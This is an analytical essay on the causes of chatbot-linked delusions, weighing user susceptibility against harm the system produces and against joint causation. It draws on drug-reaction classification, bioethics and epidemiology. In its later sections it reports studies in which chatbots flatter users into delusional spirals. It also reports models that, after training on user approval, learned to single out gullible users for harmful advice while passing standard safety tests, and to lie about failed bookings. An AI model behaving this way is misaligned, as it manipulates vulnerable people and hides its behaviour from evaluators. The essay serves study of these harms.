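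The links that involve the chatbot are mostly conjecture. Hudon and Stip call their pathways heuristic and make no causal claim. Of the seven articles on AI psychosis that Diel and colleagues found, six were conceptual. In the seventh, Yeung and colleagues tested several chatbots with simulated users who expressed increasingly delusional thoughts. All the models could reinforce the delusions to some degree, and they were more likely to do so when the user only hinted at them. This study is evidence that chatbots validate delusions, but not that validation makes a real person's delusion stronger or longer-lasting.

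Even a well-documented case can leave the trigger uncertain. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe, during long chatbot sessions, that she could communicate with her dead brother. The chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her that she was not crazy. But she had also been sleeping too little and taking prescription stimulants for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and stimulants alone can bring on psychosis. The diathesis-stress model can fit all of these facts, because almost anything that happens in the weeks before a breakdown can be called a stressor and anyone who breaks down can be called vulnerable. The model is therefore a poor test of whether the chatbot mattered, although it gives her doctors a useful checklist.

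### Illness that begins before the conversations

Olisaeloka and colleagues propose a cycle in which a vulnerable user, intensive use and an agreeable chatbot reinforce one another. They consider it equally plausible that illness comes first and leads to heavy use, which then worsens the illness.

The usual course of psychosis makes this order easy to miss. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) reports that anxiety, depression and irritability usually appear two to four weeks before the first delusions or hallucinations. Loneliness and negative emotions also make people more likely to start talking to a chatbot. Someone could therefore become anxious in the first week of March, begin confiding in a chatbot in the second and develop delusions in the fourth. It would seem to the family, and perhaps to the patient, that the trouble started with the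 chatbot. Diel and colleagues note that people in the early stages of a first episode were already typing questions about their strange experiences into search engines, and a chatbot is now an obvious place to ask.

Some evidence supports this order in a milder condition. Diel and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues, who surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression in the first survey predicted dependence on chatbots in the second, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The adolescents' wish to escape their problems accounted for at least part of the link. These results favor the idea that distress drives use, but the study was not about psychosis, and two surveys could miss harm that develops and fades between them.

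Tong and colleagues list four things that a reported case might be:

- a psychotic illness that has merely taken its themes from AI;
- a psychosis that AI-related stress set off in a vulnerable person;
- a strongly held idea that a chatbot reinforced but that falls short of psychosis;
- a mood disorder, such as mania, with delusions about AI.

The diathesis-stress model applies in full to only one of the four cases, that of a vulnerable person whose psychosis was set off by AI-related stress. Tong and colleagues say that existing reports aren't enough to reliably distinguish the four.

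### A warning from genetics

In *Influence of Life Stress on Depression* (2003), Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported one of the best-known joint effects in psychiatry. Among 847 young New Zealanders, stressful events predicted depression more strongly in people with a short version of a gene involved in transporting serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Many similar studies followed, most of them on candidate genes, which researchers pick in advance because the biology looks relevant. In 2012, Quaedflieg and Smeets described the evidence on the serotonin gene as accumulating, but cautioned that attempts to replicate such findings were fairly rare.

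Richard Border and colleagues then tested 18 of the most-studied candidate genes, including this one, in samples of about 62,000 to 443,000 people. The title of their 2019 paper begins *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*. They found no convincing effect of the genes on depression, alone or jointly with stress, and as a group the genes were no more associated with depression than other genes. Yet *The ontology of mental health disorders* (2025) still gives variations in serotonin transporter genes as an example of a diathesis.

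Border and colleagues did not refute the diathesis-stress model as a whole. Quaedflieg and Smeets put the heritability of major depression at around 40%, an estimate from family and twin studies that doesn't depend on any candidate gene. Genes and hardship can both matter even if a claim about one particular gene and one kind of hardship is false. Similarly, susceptible people are quite plausibly more at risk from a sycophantic chatbot, but this doesn't make a specific finding about, say, lonely people and late-night use any more reliable.

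Small samples are one reason such findings go wrong. The risk of a first psychotic episode is almost fifty times as high among people with early signs of other mental disorders as in the general population. Suppose heavy chatbot use doubled everyone's risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling within a year, by the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about 1,800 heavy and 1,800 light users from the high-risk group, but about 88,000 of each from the general population.

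If a study recruited 1,800 heavy and 1,800 light users from each population, it would find about 46 episodes among heavy users and 23 among light users in the high-risk group. In the general population it would find perhaps one or two in total. The researchers might well report that chatbots harm only people with a predisposition, even though they had recruited too few people from the general population to know.

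Another reason is the number of combinations that researchers can try. Hudon and Stip suggest studying how exposure and vulnerability combine, which is the right kind of test. Their examples of exposure are hours of use, nighttime use and emotional intensity, and their examples of vulnerability are trauma, disturbed sleep and schizotypy (a set of traits related to schizophrenia), which makes nine pairs. If no pair had a real joint effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level would still be 37%. Disturbed sleep is particularly awkward because Hudon and Stip also list it as a possible effect of chatbot use, so researchers would have to measure it before the heavy use began.

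Researchers can reduce the risk of a false finding by choosing one predisposition and one trigger to test before they collect data, then repeating the test on a second sample. In depression research, Border's result came sixteen years after Caspi's.

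## The view that the system creates the vulnerability

The diathesis-stress model begins with a predisposition the person already has. On the produced-vulnerability view, some people who were harmed may have been no more susceptible than anyone else until they started using the product. This is similar to what medicine has long called iatrogenic harm, which is harm caused by a treatment or the person who gives it.

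### Harm from treatment

The social critic Ivan Illich made the idea famous in *Medical Nemesis* (1975), which describes the medical establishment as a major threat to health. He included ordinary harms such as side effects, but his larger complaint was that medicine weakens people's ability to cope with pain, sickness and death, and so makes them need more medicine. His argument is about how medicine makes whole societies vulnerable. It provides no way to tell whether a particular drug harmed a particular patient, for which pharmacologists have more precise methods.

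In 1977, Rawlins and Thompson sorted adverse drug reactions into two types. Type A reactions, such as bleeding from a blood thinner, are an excess of the drug's normal effect. They depend on the dose and can happen to nearly anyone. Type B reactions usually have little to do with the drug's normal effect and happen only in susceptible patients. *In Vitro Assays in Severe Cutaneous Adverse Drug Reactions* classifies 75% to 80% of all reactions as type A and the rest as type B. The abacavir reaction is type B, so the trait view's clear success in medicine comes from the less common type. But type A reactions also affect some patients more than others. *Adverse Drug Reaction Trajectories in Older Adults* warns that they are especially dangerous in older people, because age amplifies the drug's expected effects.

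Later authors added types for harm that builds up over time. Months of treatment with corticosteroids, for example, can suppress the body's own production of cortisol. A patient who then stops the tablets suddenly, or catches a serious infection, can become dangerously ill. Doctors can test for this susceptibility, as they can for a gene variant, but the patient didn't have it before treatment.

Jeffrey Aronson and Robin Ferner proposed a different scheme in *Joining the DoTS* (2003), which describes every reaction by its dose, its timing and the patient's susceptibility. According to Medical Algorithms' *DoTS Dosing Timing Susceptibility Classification of Adverse Drug Reactions*, a reaction may occur at an overdose, an ordinary dose or a dose too low to treat anyone, and it may come with the first dose or after a long delay. Susceptibility may come from genes, age, sex, altered physiology,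 disease or an outside factor such as another drug. The older scheme treated type B reactions as independent of dose, but in Aronson and Ferner's scheme dose always matters, and susceptible patients are those who react at doses that leave others unharmed.

| | Abacavir reaction | Cortisol suppression by corticosteroids | Delusion that grows in chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Harms some carriers at doses that others tolerate | Ordinary treatment doses | Unknown; hours, messages and degree of flattery could all count |
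| Timing | Within six weeks | Usually weeks to months | Three weeks in one published case |
| Susceptibility | A gene variant | Most people, if treatment lasts long enough | Unknown, and may change with use |

Psychotherapy is a closer comparison than tablets, since it consists mostly of conversation. Scott Lilienfeld's *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm* (2007) lists therapies that can leave people worse off. Lilienfeld gave particular weight to randomized trials, because a patient who gets worse during therapy might have got worse without it. The list includes crisis debriefing, in which a counselor takes people back through a traumatic event soon after it happened. Richard Mayou and colleagues followed up road accident victims three years after a trial of debriefing. Victims with severe early symptoms tended to stay ill if they had been debriefed and to recover if they had not.

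Recovered-memory therapy, also on Lilienfeld's list, looks more like a delusional conversation with a chatbot. Therapists used hypnosis, guided imagery and repeated prompting to look for memories of childhood abuse in patients who had reported none. Some patients developed very confident memories of things that had never happened. They may have been more suggestible than most people, but their false memories formed during therapy.

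The comparison with medicine fails in several ways. Nobody prescribes a chatbot, so nobody takes a history beforehand or decides when the user should stop. There is also no diagnosis, and often no illness whose relief could justify a risk. Dohnány and colleagues cite estimates that put use for companionship, emotional support and personal advice at 2% to 24%. Someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet is not being treated for anything. Researchers also have no agreed unit of dose, and an hour of help with a spreadsheet is hardly the same exposure as an hour of reassurance about a conspiracy.

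General-purpose chatbots also fall outside the rules for medical devices, because companies don't market them as medical products. Dohnány and colleagues propose a central reporting platform modeled on Britain's "yellow card" system for suspected drug reactions. Users, teachers and therapists could report new kinds of harm as they appeared. These reports would help reveal unexpected problems, but not how common they were, because people wouldn't usually report conversations that went well.

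### When help makes people more vulnerable

Philosophers have a related idea that applies outside medicine. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) distinguishes three overlapping kinds of vulnerability. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and depending on other people. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, as when a flood drives a family from its home. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive relationships, political oppression, and responses to someone's vulnerability that make it worse or create a new one. It typically leaves people with less control over their lives.

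Rogers gave an example in a podcast interview, Just Emergencies' *Vulnerability Part 1* (2021). A government pays for a carer to visit an elderly woman so that she can keep living at home. The arrangement may be kind and sensible, but it also leaves her alone with someone who could abuse her without relatives or staff noticing.

A chatbot could make a widower who lives alone easier to harm by comforting him. He talks to it every evening, and after a while he stops returning his sister's calls. Three months later he feels less lonely, but there is nobody left to tell him that one of his ideas is strange.

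Rogers and colleagues also distinguish a vulnerability that a person could develop from one that the person has now. Everyone could go hungry, but few people in rich countries are currently in danger of starving. This distinction helps assess the claim that anyone who developed delusions must have had a hidden susceptibility. If the claim means only that such a breakdown was possible for them, it may be true of nearly everybody, and it doesn't explain why a particular person came to be in danger when they did.

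The concept also applies to companies' efforts to protect users. Rogers and colleagues criticize the Australian government's 2007 intervention in remote Aboriginal communities, which aimed to protect children from sexual abuse. In their view, the intervention equated vulnerability with incompetence and created new vulnerabilities. A company that identified lonely users and closed their accounts could make the same mistake.

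Rogers admitted in the interview that the concept of pathogenic vulnerability isn't finished and that it can be tricky to distinguish from situational vulnerability. The difference depends largely on whether the circumstances are unjust, so calling the widower's vulnerability pathogenic is partly a moral judgment about the product. The label doesn't establish how often such cases occur.

### A feedback loop between user and chatbot

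A chatbot's replies depend on what the user has written, whereas a tablet contains the same drug whatever the patient believes. With a chatbot, what the user is exposed to and the user's condition can therefore change together. Dohnány and colleagues call their account of this process bidirectional belief amplification.

Suppose a woman sees that her colleagues went to lunch without her and asks a chatbot whether they meant to exclude her. The chatbot, whose training favors agreement, replies that her suspicion is understandable. Because she already suspected this, she gives the reply more weight than she would have given a contrary one, and its fluent, confident tone makes it sound like an independent opinion. In her next message she writes that her colleagues are excluding her. The chatbot generates its next reply from the conversation so far, including that message, so it may treat the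 exclusion as fact. She may also start to feel that the chatbot understands her better than her colleagues do. If she starts avoiding them, she loses the chance to learn that the lunch was an oversight.

Dohnány and colleagues compare the extreme case to folie à deux, a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The chatbot only has to keep producing text that fits the role it has taken on in the conversation, and they don't suggest that it literally believes anything.

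They tested the loop by having two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Every conversation began with the missed lunch and lasted ten turns. They ran ten conversations for each pairing of user and chatbot, 300 in all. A third copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

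Dohnány and colleagues then used a regression to test whether the paranoia in one message predicted the paranoia in the next, after allowing for the pairing, the stage of the conversation and each speaker's earlier level of paranoia. They found influence in both directions, with a coefficient of 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot.

Multiplied together, these coefficients give about 0.17, so an extra point of paranoia in the user's message would return to the user through the chatbot as about a sixth of a point. That alone does not imply a runaway loop. Whether paranoia kept growing would depend on how much of it carried over from the user's own previous message. The coefficients also reflect how one model writes both parts when researchers assign it the roles. Dohnány and colleagues accept that the simulation is weak evidence about human thinking. It is better evidence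 that GPT-4o-mini adapts to a paranoid user in ways that could be unhelpful.

### How a rational user could spiral

The feedback loop seems to depend on human weaknesses, such as favoring evidence for what one already believes. But a user without such weaknesses could still go wrong.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that he has discovered a new law of physics, which is odds of 1 to 99. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, he should multiply these odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if he is right than if he is wrong. He treats each confirming reply from a chatbot as twice as likely if he is right, so each one doubles the odds. After six replies they are 64 to 99, a probability of 39%. After seven they are 128 to 99, or 56%, and after fourteen he is more than 99% sure.

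His arithmetic is correct, but he was wrong to double the odds. If the chatbot would have agreed with him whether or not he was right, its agreement is not evidence and the odds should stay at 1 to 99. Seven replies in one conversation are also not independent opinions, because the chatbot can see the earlier replies when it writes each new one.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a model of this problem in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In their example, a user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. In the model, vaccines are safe, but she starts out undecided, at 50%. In each round she states an opinion at random according to her current belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.

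The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood. If the chatbot is replying impartially, it reports one of them at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing evidence if necessary. The user applies Bayes' rule as if every reply were impartial. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds.

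Each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4). To get from even odds to 99% confidence in the falsehood, she needs 12 more replies that support it than support the truth. An impartial chatbot will rarely produce that large a difference. With a sycophantic chatbot, every step toward the falsehood makes her more likely to state it, and so more likely to hear it confirmed. The table shows what these assumptions imply if the conversation can go on forever.

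| Sycophantic replies | Confidence in the falsehood above which the next reply will probably support it | Chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 0.8% |
| 10% | Never | 3% |
| 50% | 60% | 31% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy. Although their 100-round limit left less time for slow spirals, even 10% sycophantic replies raised the rate of spiraling significantly, and at 100% half the simulated users spiraled. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer simulated users than the sycophantic one at every level above zero. The feedback between user and chatbot therefore caused more harm than false statements alone.

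The first of two remedies they then tried was to limit the chatbot to choosing between true headlines. This lowered the rate of spirals but didn't eliminate them. When the user states the falsehood, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two headlines supports it, while an impartial reply would support it 40% of the time. A chatbot with more headlines to choose from could nearly always find one that did.

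The other remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. The warned user estimated how often it was as they talked. Spirals became much rarer, but when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery was so frequent that she recognized it. With both remedies in place, some users still spiraled, perhaps because carefully chosen truths are harder to recognize as flattery. Chandra and colleagues point out that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two men in widely reported cases, both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but kept spiraling.

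All the users in this model are identical, which is awkward for the trait view. Some end up sure of the truth and others sure of the falsehood, purely because of which opinion they happened to state and which headlines came up. A researcher who compared the two groups at the start would find no difference between them. After twenty rounds the researcher would find one, because a user who is by then 80% sure of the falsehood is much more likely to reach 99%. Someone who first examined the users at that point could easily mistake this difference for a predisposition.

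Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper bound on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. This seems too strong, because their ideal user has no friends, newspapers or doctor, and learns about vaccines only from the chatbot. A real person may reason worse and still be safer, because a sister laughs at the idea or because the person doesn't take chatbots seriously.

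The outcome also depends on the user's initial belief. A user who gives the falsehood a 1% chance will state the truth 99 times out of 100, and the sycophantic chatbot will confirm it. The model therefore better explains how an undecided person could become certain than how anyone comes to take an outlandish idea seriously. The man with the new law of physics reached 56% only because he kept asking about an idea he thought was probably wrong.

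### Training that rewards changing the user

In Chandra and colleagues' model, the chatbot agrees with whatever the user has just said. The spiral is a side effect of this agreement, not of any attempt to convince her. Training can also reward a system for changing people. This has been described formally by researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people want.

Alignment methods usually represent a person's preferences with a single fixed reward function, a formula that scores what the system does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead models a person who can change. It uses θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person judges the system. The function *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) gives the probability that, after the system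 takes action *a*, the world goes from state *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′. This puts the produced-vulnerability view in mathematical form, because the user's condition is one of the variables that the system's actions change, whereas the trait view comes close to treating θ as fixed.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If a system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two recommendations and rises with each further one. Over any period longer than two steps, the system therefore maximizes the total by turning him into a conspiracy theorist, though he would have objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn by maximizing clicks over time have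 roughly this objective.

Scoring everything by the person's original preferences isn't safe either. Suppose Charlie starts using a therapy chatbot while he still approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. A chatbot that served those initial preferences would keep encouraging the habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, and each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing.

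One difficulty is that influence can be good. A therapist who persuades a frightened patient to ride in an elevator also changes what the patient wants, and the patient may later be glad. Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematics can describe welcome and unwelcome influence. Evidence that a chatbot changed a user would therefore not be enough to show that it harmed them.

### Training that singles out susceptible users

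Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user approval produces manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs up or down. The researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot on this feedback and collected new conversations.

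In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit violence. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model began to give it within a few rounds of training. The researchers then had most users reward good advice and only a minority reward encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them when the researchers used other cues.

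Ordinary testing could easily miss this behavior. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored no worse than the original. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often worked better. In a flight-booking task, however, the chatbot trained with the filter learned to talk users out of booking, instead of learning to lie that failed bookings had succeeded, as it did without the filter.

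The therapy experiment supports the joint-cause view more than the produced-vulnerability view. The gullible users were gullible from the first message, and each conversation was a single exchange, so the chatbot had no time to make them that way. The harm required both their gullibility and a model trained with rewards for exploiting them. A researcher who knew only which users were harmed would find that they were the gullible ones and might conclude that gullibility fully explained the harm, even though the chatbot had given them different advice from the advice it gave other users.

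In another setting, the system came closer to creating the vulnerability. Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked the chatbot for advice. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users then chose the harmful option much more often. But the researchers had arranged for users who made that choice to enjoy it and rate the chatbot more highly, a setup they call unrealistic.

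In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update, trained partly on users' clicks, that made the model more sycophantic. The company describes a general change in behavior rather than one that singled out particular users.

A chatbot can also treat people differently without being trained on their clicks. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher reported that several models they had trained to sound warmer made more mistakes and more often endorsed users' false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad. Neither result shows that a commercial chatbot has learned to pick out gullible users because those users reward it.

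### From simulated users to real ones

A skeptic could object that all three simulations assume what is in dispute. Dohnány and colleagues instructed some of their chatbots to reinforce paranoia. Chandra and colleagues' simulated users have to update their beliefs after every reply. Williams and colleagues decided in advance that gullible users would reward bad advice. With different assumptions, the same programs might have shown no effect.

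The objection is right about how common the harm is, since none of these studies can distinguish a world where one heavy user in a hundred spirals from one where one in ten million does. But a model can still show that something is possible. Anyone who says that only irrational people could be led into a false belief by an agreeable chatbot has to explain what is wrong with the warned user's reasoning. Williams and colleagues also used real language models with invented users, so they observed what training did to those models rather than assuming it.

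Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only a small share of real users to reward harmful answers, which is plausible. They also cite Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback made a model better at convincing real people that its wrong answers were right. Dohnány and colleagues cite experiments by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot in which people's own judgments became more biased after they worked with a biased AI system. These changes are much smaller than a delusion, but they occurred in real people.

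Doctors who suspect a drug often stop it and see whether the symptoms fade. Families and psychiatrists can do the same with a chatbot, but the result is hard to interpret because someone in hospital may stop using the chatbot, start medication and begin to sleep again in the same week. Failure to recover would not rule out the chatbot as a cause either, because the vulnerability from corticosteroids also persists after the last tablet. New-onset cases, in people with no psychiatric history, seem to be the most direct evidence for the produced-vulnerability view, but nobody measured these people's susceptibility beforehand.

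A trial with healthy volunteers could measure whether a chatbot makes people more susceptible to unsupported claims, without waiting for anyone to become ill. Researchers could test how readily each volunteer accepts such claims, randomly assign the volunteers to a flattering or a careful chatbot for a month, and then test them again with new claims from another source. If the flattering chatbot's users accepted more of the new claims than the other group, that would suggest it had made them more credulous in general, rather than only strengthening the beliefs they discussed with it.

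## Whether harm can be divided between user and system

Even if a trial showed that a flattering chatbot makes people more credulous, the family of a man who had a breakdown would probably still want to know how much of it was due to the chatbot and how much to him. A defender of the trait view would attribute nearly all of it to him. On the joint-cause view, the question may have no answer, because neither the chatbot nor the man would have produced the harm alone.

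### Why variation is a poor guide to causes

Biologists have had the same argument about genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, you can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick is meaningless. Lewontin argued that when causes interact this way, nobody can say how much each contributed to a single result.

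Researchers often ask how much of the variation in height across a population is associated with differences in genes, rather than how much of one man's height came from his genes. The usual method, analysis of variance, splits the variation into a part associated with genes, a part associated with environment, a part that depends on the combination of the two, and a remainder. Lewontin objected that these shares describe only one population at one time. They can change completely when the mix of people or environments changes, even if the causes work as before.

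Consider some invented rates of serious harm per 100,000 user-years, where a user-year is one person using the product for a year:

| | Cautious system | Agreeable system |
|---|---|---|
| Robust users | 2 | 4 |
| Susceptible users | 10 | 60 |

Suppose 5% of users are susceptible, and the company gives the agreeable system to some users regardless of who they are. An analysis of variance would divide the variation in users' risk as follows.

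| Users with the agreeable system | Share that goes with the user | Share that goes with the system | Joint share | Harm prevented if everyone had the cautious system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 9% | 51% | 15% |
| 50% | 60% | 6% | 34% | 48% |
| 90% | 91% | 1% | 7% | 62% |

The four rates stay the same throughout. As the agreeable system spreads, the system's share of the variation falls from 9% to 1%, while the harm that the company could prevent by withdrawing it rises from 15% to 62%. The system's share falls because nearly everyone ends up with the same system, so differences between systems account for little of the variation.

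Lewontin also warned that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. If the company gave the agreeable system to all its users instead of half, differences between systems would disappear, but the variation in risk would grow by 84%, because every susceptible user would now have the system most dangerous for them.

Another problem arises when the environment responds to the person. Lewontin described a case in which a gene affects skin color, which leads to discrimination in hiring and so to a lower income. An analysis of variance would count the resulting differences in economic success as heritable. Similarly, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that gave bad advice only to gullible users, and the same analysis would attribute the resulting harm to the users' gullibility.

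The method does work when the effects add up. If the agreeable system caused two extra harms per 100,000 user-years in both groups, the difference between the systems would be the same whatever the mix of users. Lewontin thought researchers assumed that effects add up far more often than they had evidence for it. He cited an experiment on fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, in which many of the strains that survived best at one temperature did worse than others at another.

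Some philosophers and biologists accept only part of this criticism. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, agrees that it makes no sense to credit one factor in a single case, but accepts that one factor may account for more of the variation across a population. Northcott argues that analysis of variance measures this badly. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between an effect and a measurable factor. That difference also matters for chatbots, because a finding that 91% of the variation is associated with the user would not identify the relevant factor, which could be a gene, a lack of sleep or a lack of friends.

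### When a single result can be divided

Some joint results can be divided between their causes. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, a 1988 paper, Sober (2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Physicists can answer without looking at any other particles, because their laws give the force from each source in the same unit. If gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 3 meters per second squared, and electricity alone by 1 in the same direction, then gravity supplies three-quarters of the total. Sober contrasts this with genes and environment, where biologists have no such laws and have to compare the individual with others, so Lewontin's difficulty returns.

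Harm from a chatbot might be divisible if the user's and the chatbot's contributions can be measured in the same unit. The delusional-spiral model of Chandra and colleagues allows this by measuring both in chatbot replies. A user who starts undecided needs 12 more replies in favor of a falsehood than against it to become 99% sure of it. If a user starts out 84% sure, that initial belief is equivalent to four of those replies, and the user needs only eight more. You could say that this user's initial belief contributed a third of the total and the chatbot two-thirds.

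But a sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user has just said, so the initial belief also made those eight replies more likely. They can't be attributed entirely to the chatbot for that reason, or entirely to the user, because a different chatbot would have written something else. Even with a common unit, harm can't be divided between two causes when one affects the amount of the other. Outside the model, no one has a common unit for comparing a month of flattery with an inherited liability to psychosis.

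In moral philosophy, *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) takes the opposite view and proposes an account of partial responsibility based on partial causal contribution. Courts also divide responsibility, and Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines the different things people might mean by calling one cause more important than another. Both approaches require deciding what a causal percentage should measure before deriving one from the four rates above.

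### Shares that add up to more than 100%

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman defined a sufficient cause as a complete set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease, with nothing superfluous, and called each condition in the set a component cause. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give the example of someone left unsteady by an old head injury who breaks a hip on an icy path. The injury, the ice, the wind and the lack of a handrail could all belong to one sufficient cause, meaning that this fall would not have happened without every one of them.

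The same disease can have several sufficient causes, so a component may be essential in one case and irrelevant in another. Rothman and Greenland also count something as a cause if the disease would otherwise have come later. By this definition, a chatbot that brought on a psychotic episode five years early would be a cause of it.

Susceptible users of the agreeable system have 60 harms per 100,000 user-years. With a cautious system they would have had 10, a reduction of 83%. If they had been robust they would have had 4, a reduction of 93%. The unrounded percentages add up to about 177%.

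The total exceeds 100% because the calculation counts many of the harms twice. Two of the 60 would have happened to robust users of a cautious system. Susceptibility alone adds 8, and the agreeable system alone adds 2. The remaining 48 occur only when both are present, so removing either would prevent them. In a similar example from Rothman and Greenland, 75% of a group's head and neck cancers are attributable to smoking and 67% to alcohol. They point out that the sum of such shares has no upper limit, since each case may have many causes.

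The 83% means that of every 60 people harmed, 50 would have stayed well that year with the cautious system and 10 would not. For any one of these 60 people, it is the chance that the cautious system would have prevented the breakdown, not a share of the breakdown. This assumes that the cautious system never harms anyone the agreeable one would not have harmed.

Even if 93% of the harm was due to users' susceptibility, more than 7% could be due to the chatbot, because both can contribute to the same harm. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute over a claim from the 1970s that exposures at work caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and argued that too little was left for work. The estimate may have been too high, but this argument against it was wrong, because smoking and asbestos can both contribute to the same cancer.

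Rothman and Greenland also explain how two careful observers can reach opposite conclusions. Some strains of chicken develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow shanks in only one of them and calls the trait genetic. Another farmer keeps only that strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, sees yellow shanks only in those fed yellow corn, and calls the trait environmental. A psychiatrist who compares many users of one chatbot is like the first farmer, and an engineer who tests several chatbots on the same simulated patient is like the second.

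### Adding and multiplying risks

Whether two causes have a joint effect depends on what their combination is compared with. On the additive scale, the expected rate is the background rate plus the extra harm from each cause. In the invented example, the background rate is 2, susceptibility adds 8 and the agreeable system adds 2, so the expected rate for both is 12. On the multiplicative scale, the expected rate is the background rate multiplied by the relative risk for each cause. Susceptibility multiplies the rate by 5 and the agreeable system doubles it, so the expected rate is 2 × 5 × 2 = 20. The actual rate is 60, well above both expectations.

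The two scales often give different results. In Rothman and Greenland's example, the rate of head and neck cancer is 1 per 100,000 person-years among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. Since 3 × 4 = 12, a study that compared ratios would find no joint effect. On the additive scale, the expected rate is the baseline of 1 plus 2 for drinking and 3 for smoking, or 6, so there are 6 more cases per 100,000 person-years than expected.

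Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, favor the additive scale for public health decisions, whose costs usually depend on the number of cases. A company that reported only ratios could truthfully claim "no interaction" between loneliness and flattery even if its most agreeable chatbot did most of its harm to lonely people.

An additive excess is evidence that some people need both causes to come to harm, but its absence doesn't rule this out. Pearce and Greenland give an example that also works with lack of sleep and a flattering chatbot. Suppose that Carla breaks down if she has either one, while Dev breaks down only if he has both. Each exposure alone harms one of the two people, and the combination harms both, so the risks seem to simply add up even though Dev needs both exposures. The totals would be the same if lack of sleep were the only thing that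 could harm Carla and the chatbot were the only thing that could harm Dev.

The 48 extra harms in the invented table are therefore the minimum number of people who needed both causes, assuming that neither susceptibility nor the agreeable system ever protects anyone. The number is higher if other people, like Carla, would have been harmed by either cause alone. Population rates can show that joint causation occurs, but they can't sort every harmed user into the right category.

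### Why most harm can fall on people at low risk

Susceptible users of the agreeable system have 15 times the risk of robust ones, but most of the people harmed can still be robust. If 5% of users are susceptible and everyone has the agreeable system, a group of 100,000 users will have about 3.0 harms a year among the 5,000 susceptible users and 3.8 among the 95,000 robust ones, so robust users account for 56% of the harms.

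The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose drew attention to this pattern in the 1980s. Down syndrome, for example, is much more likely when the mother is over 40, but younger women have most of the affected babies because they have most of the babies. Rose's prevention paradox is that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person in it. Switching to the cautious system would spare only about one robust user in 50,000 from harm each year, but this would account for 1.9 of the 4.4 harms prevented among the 100,000 users.

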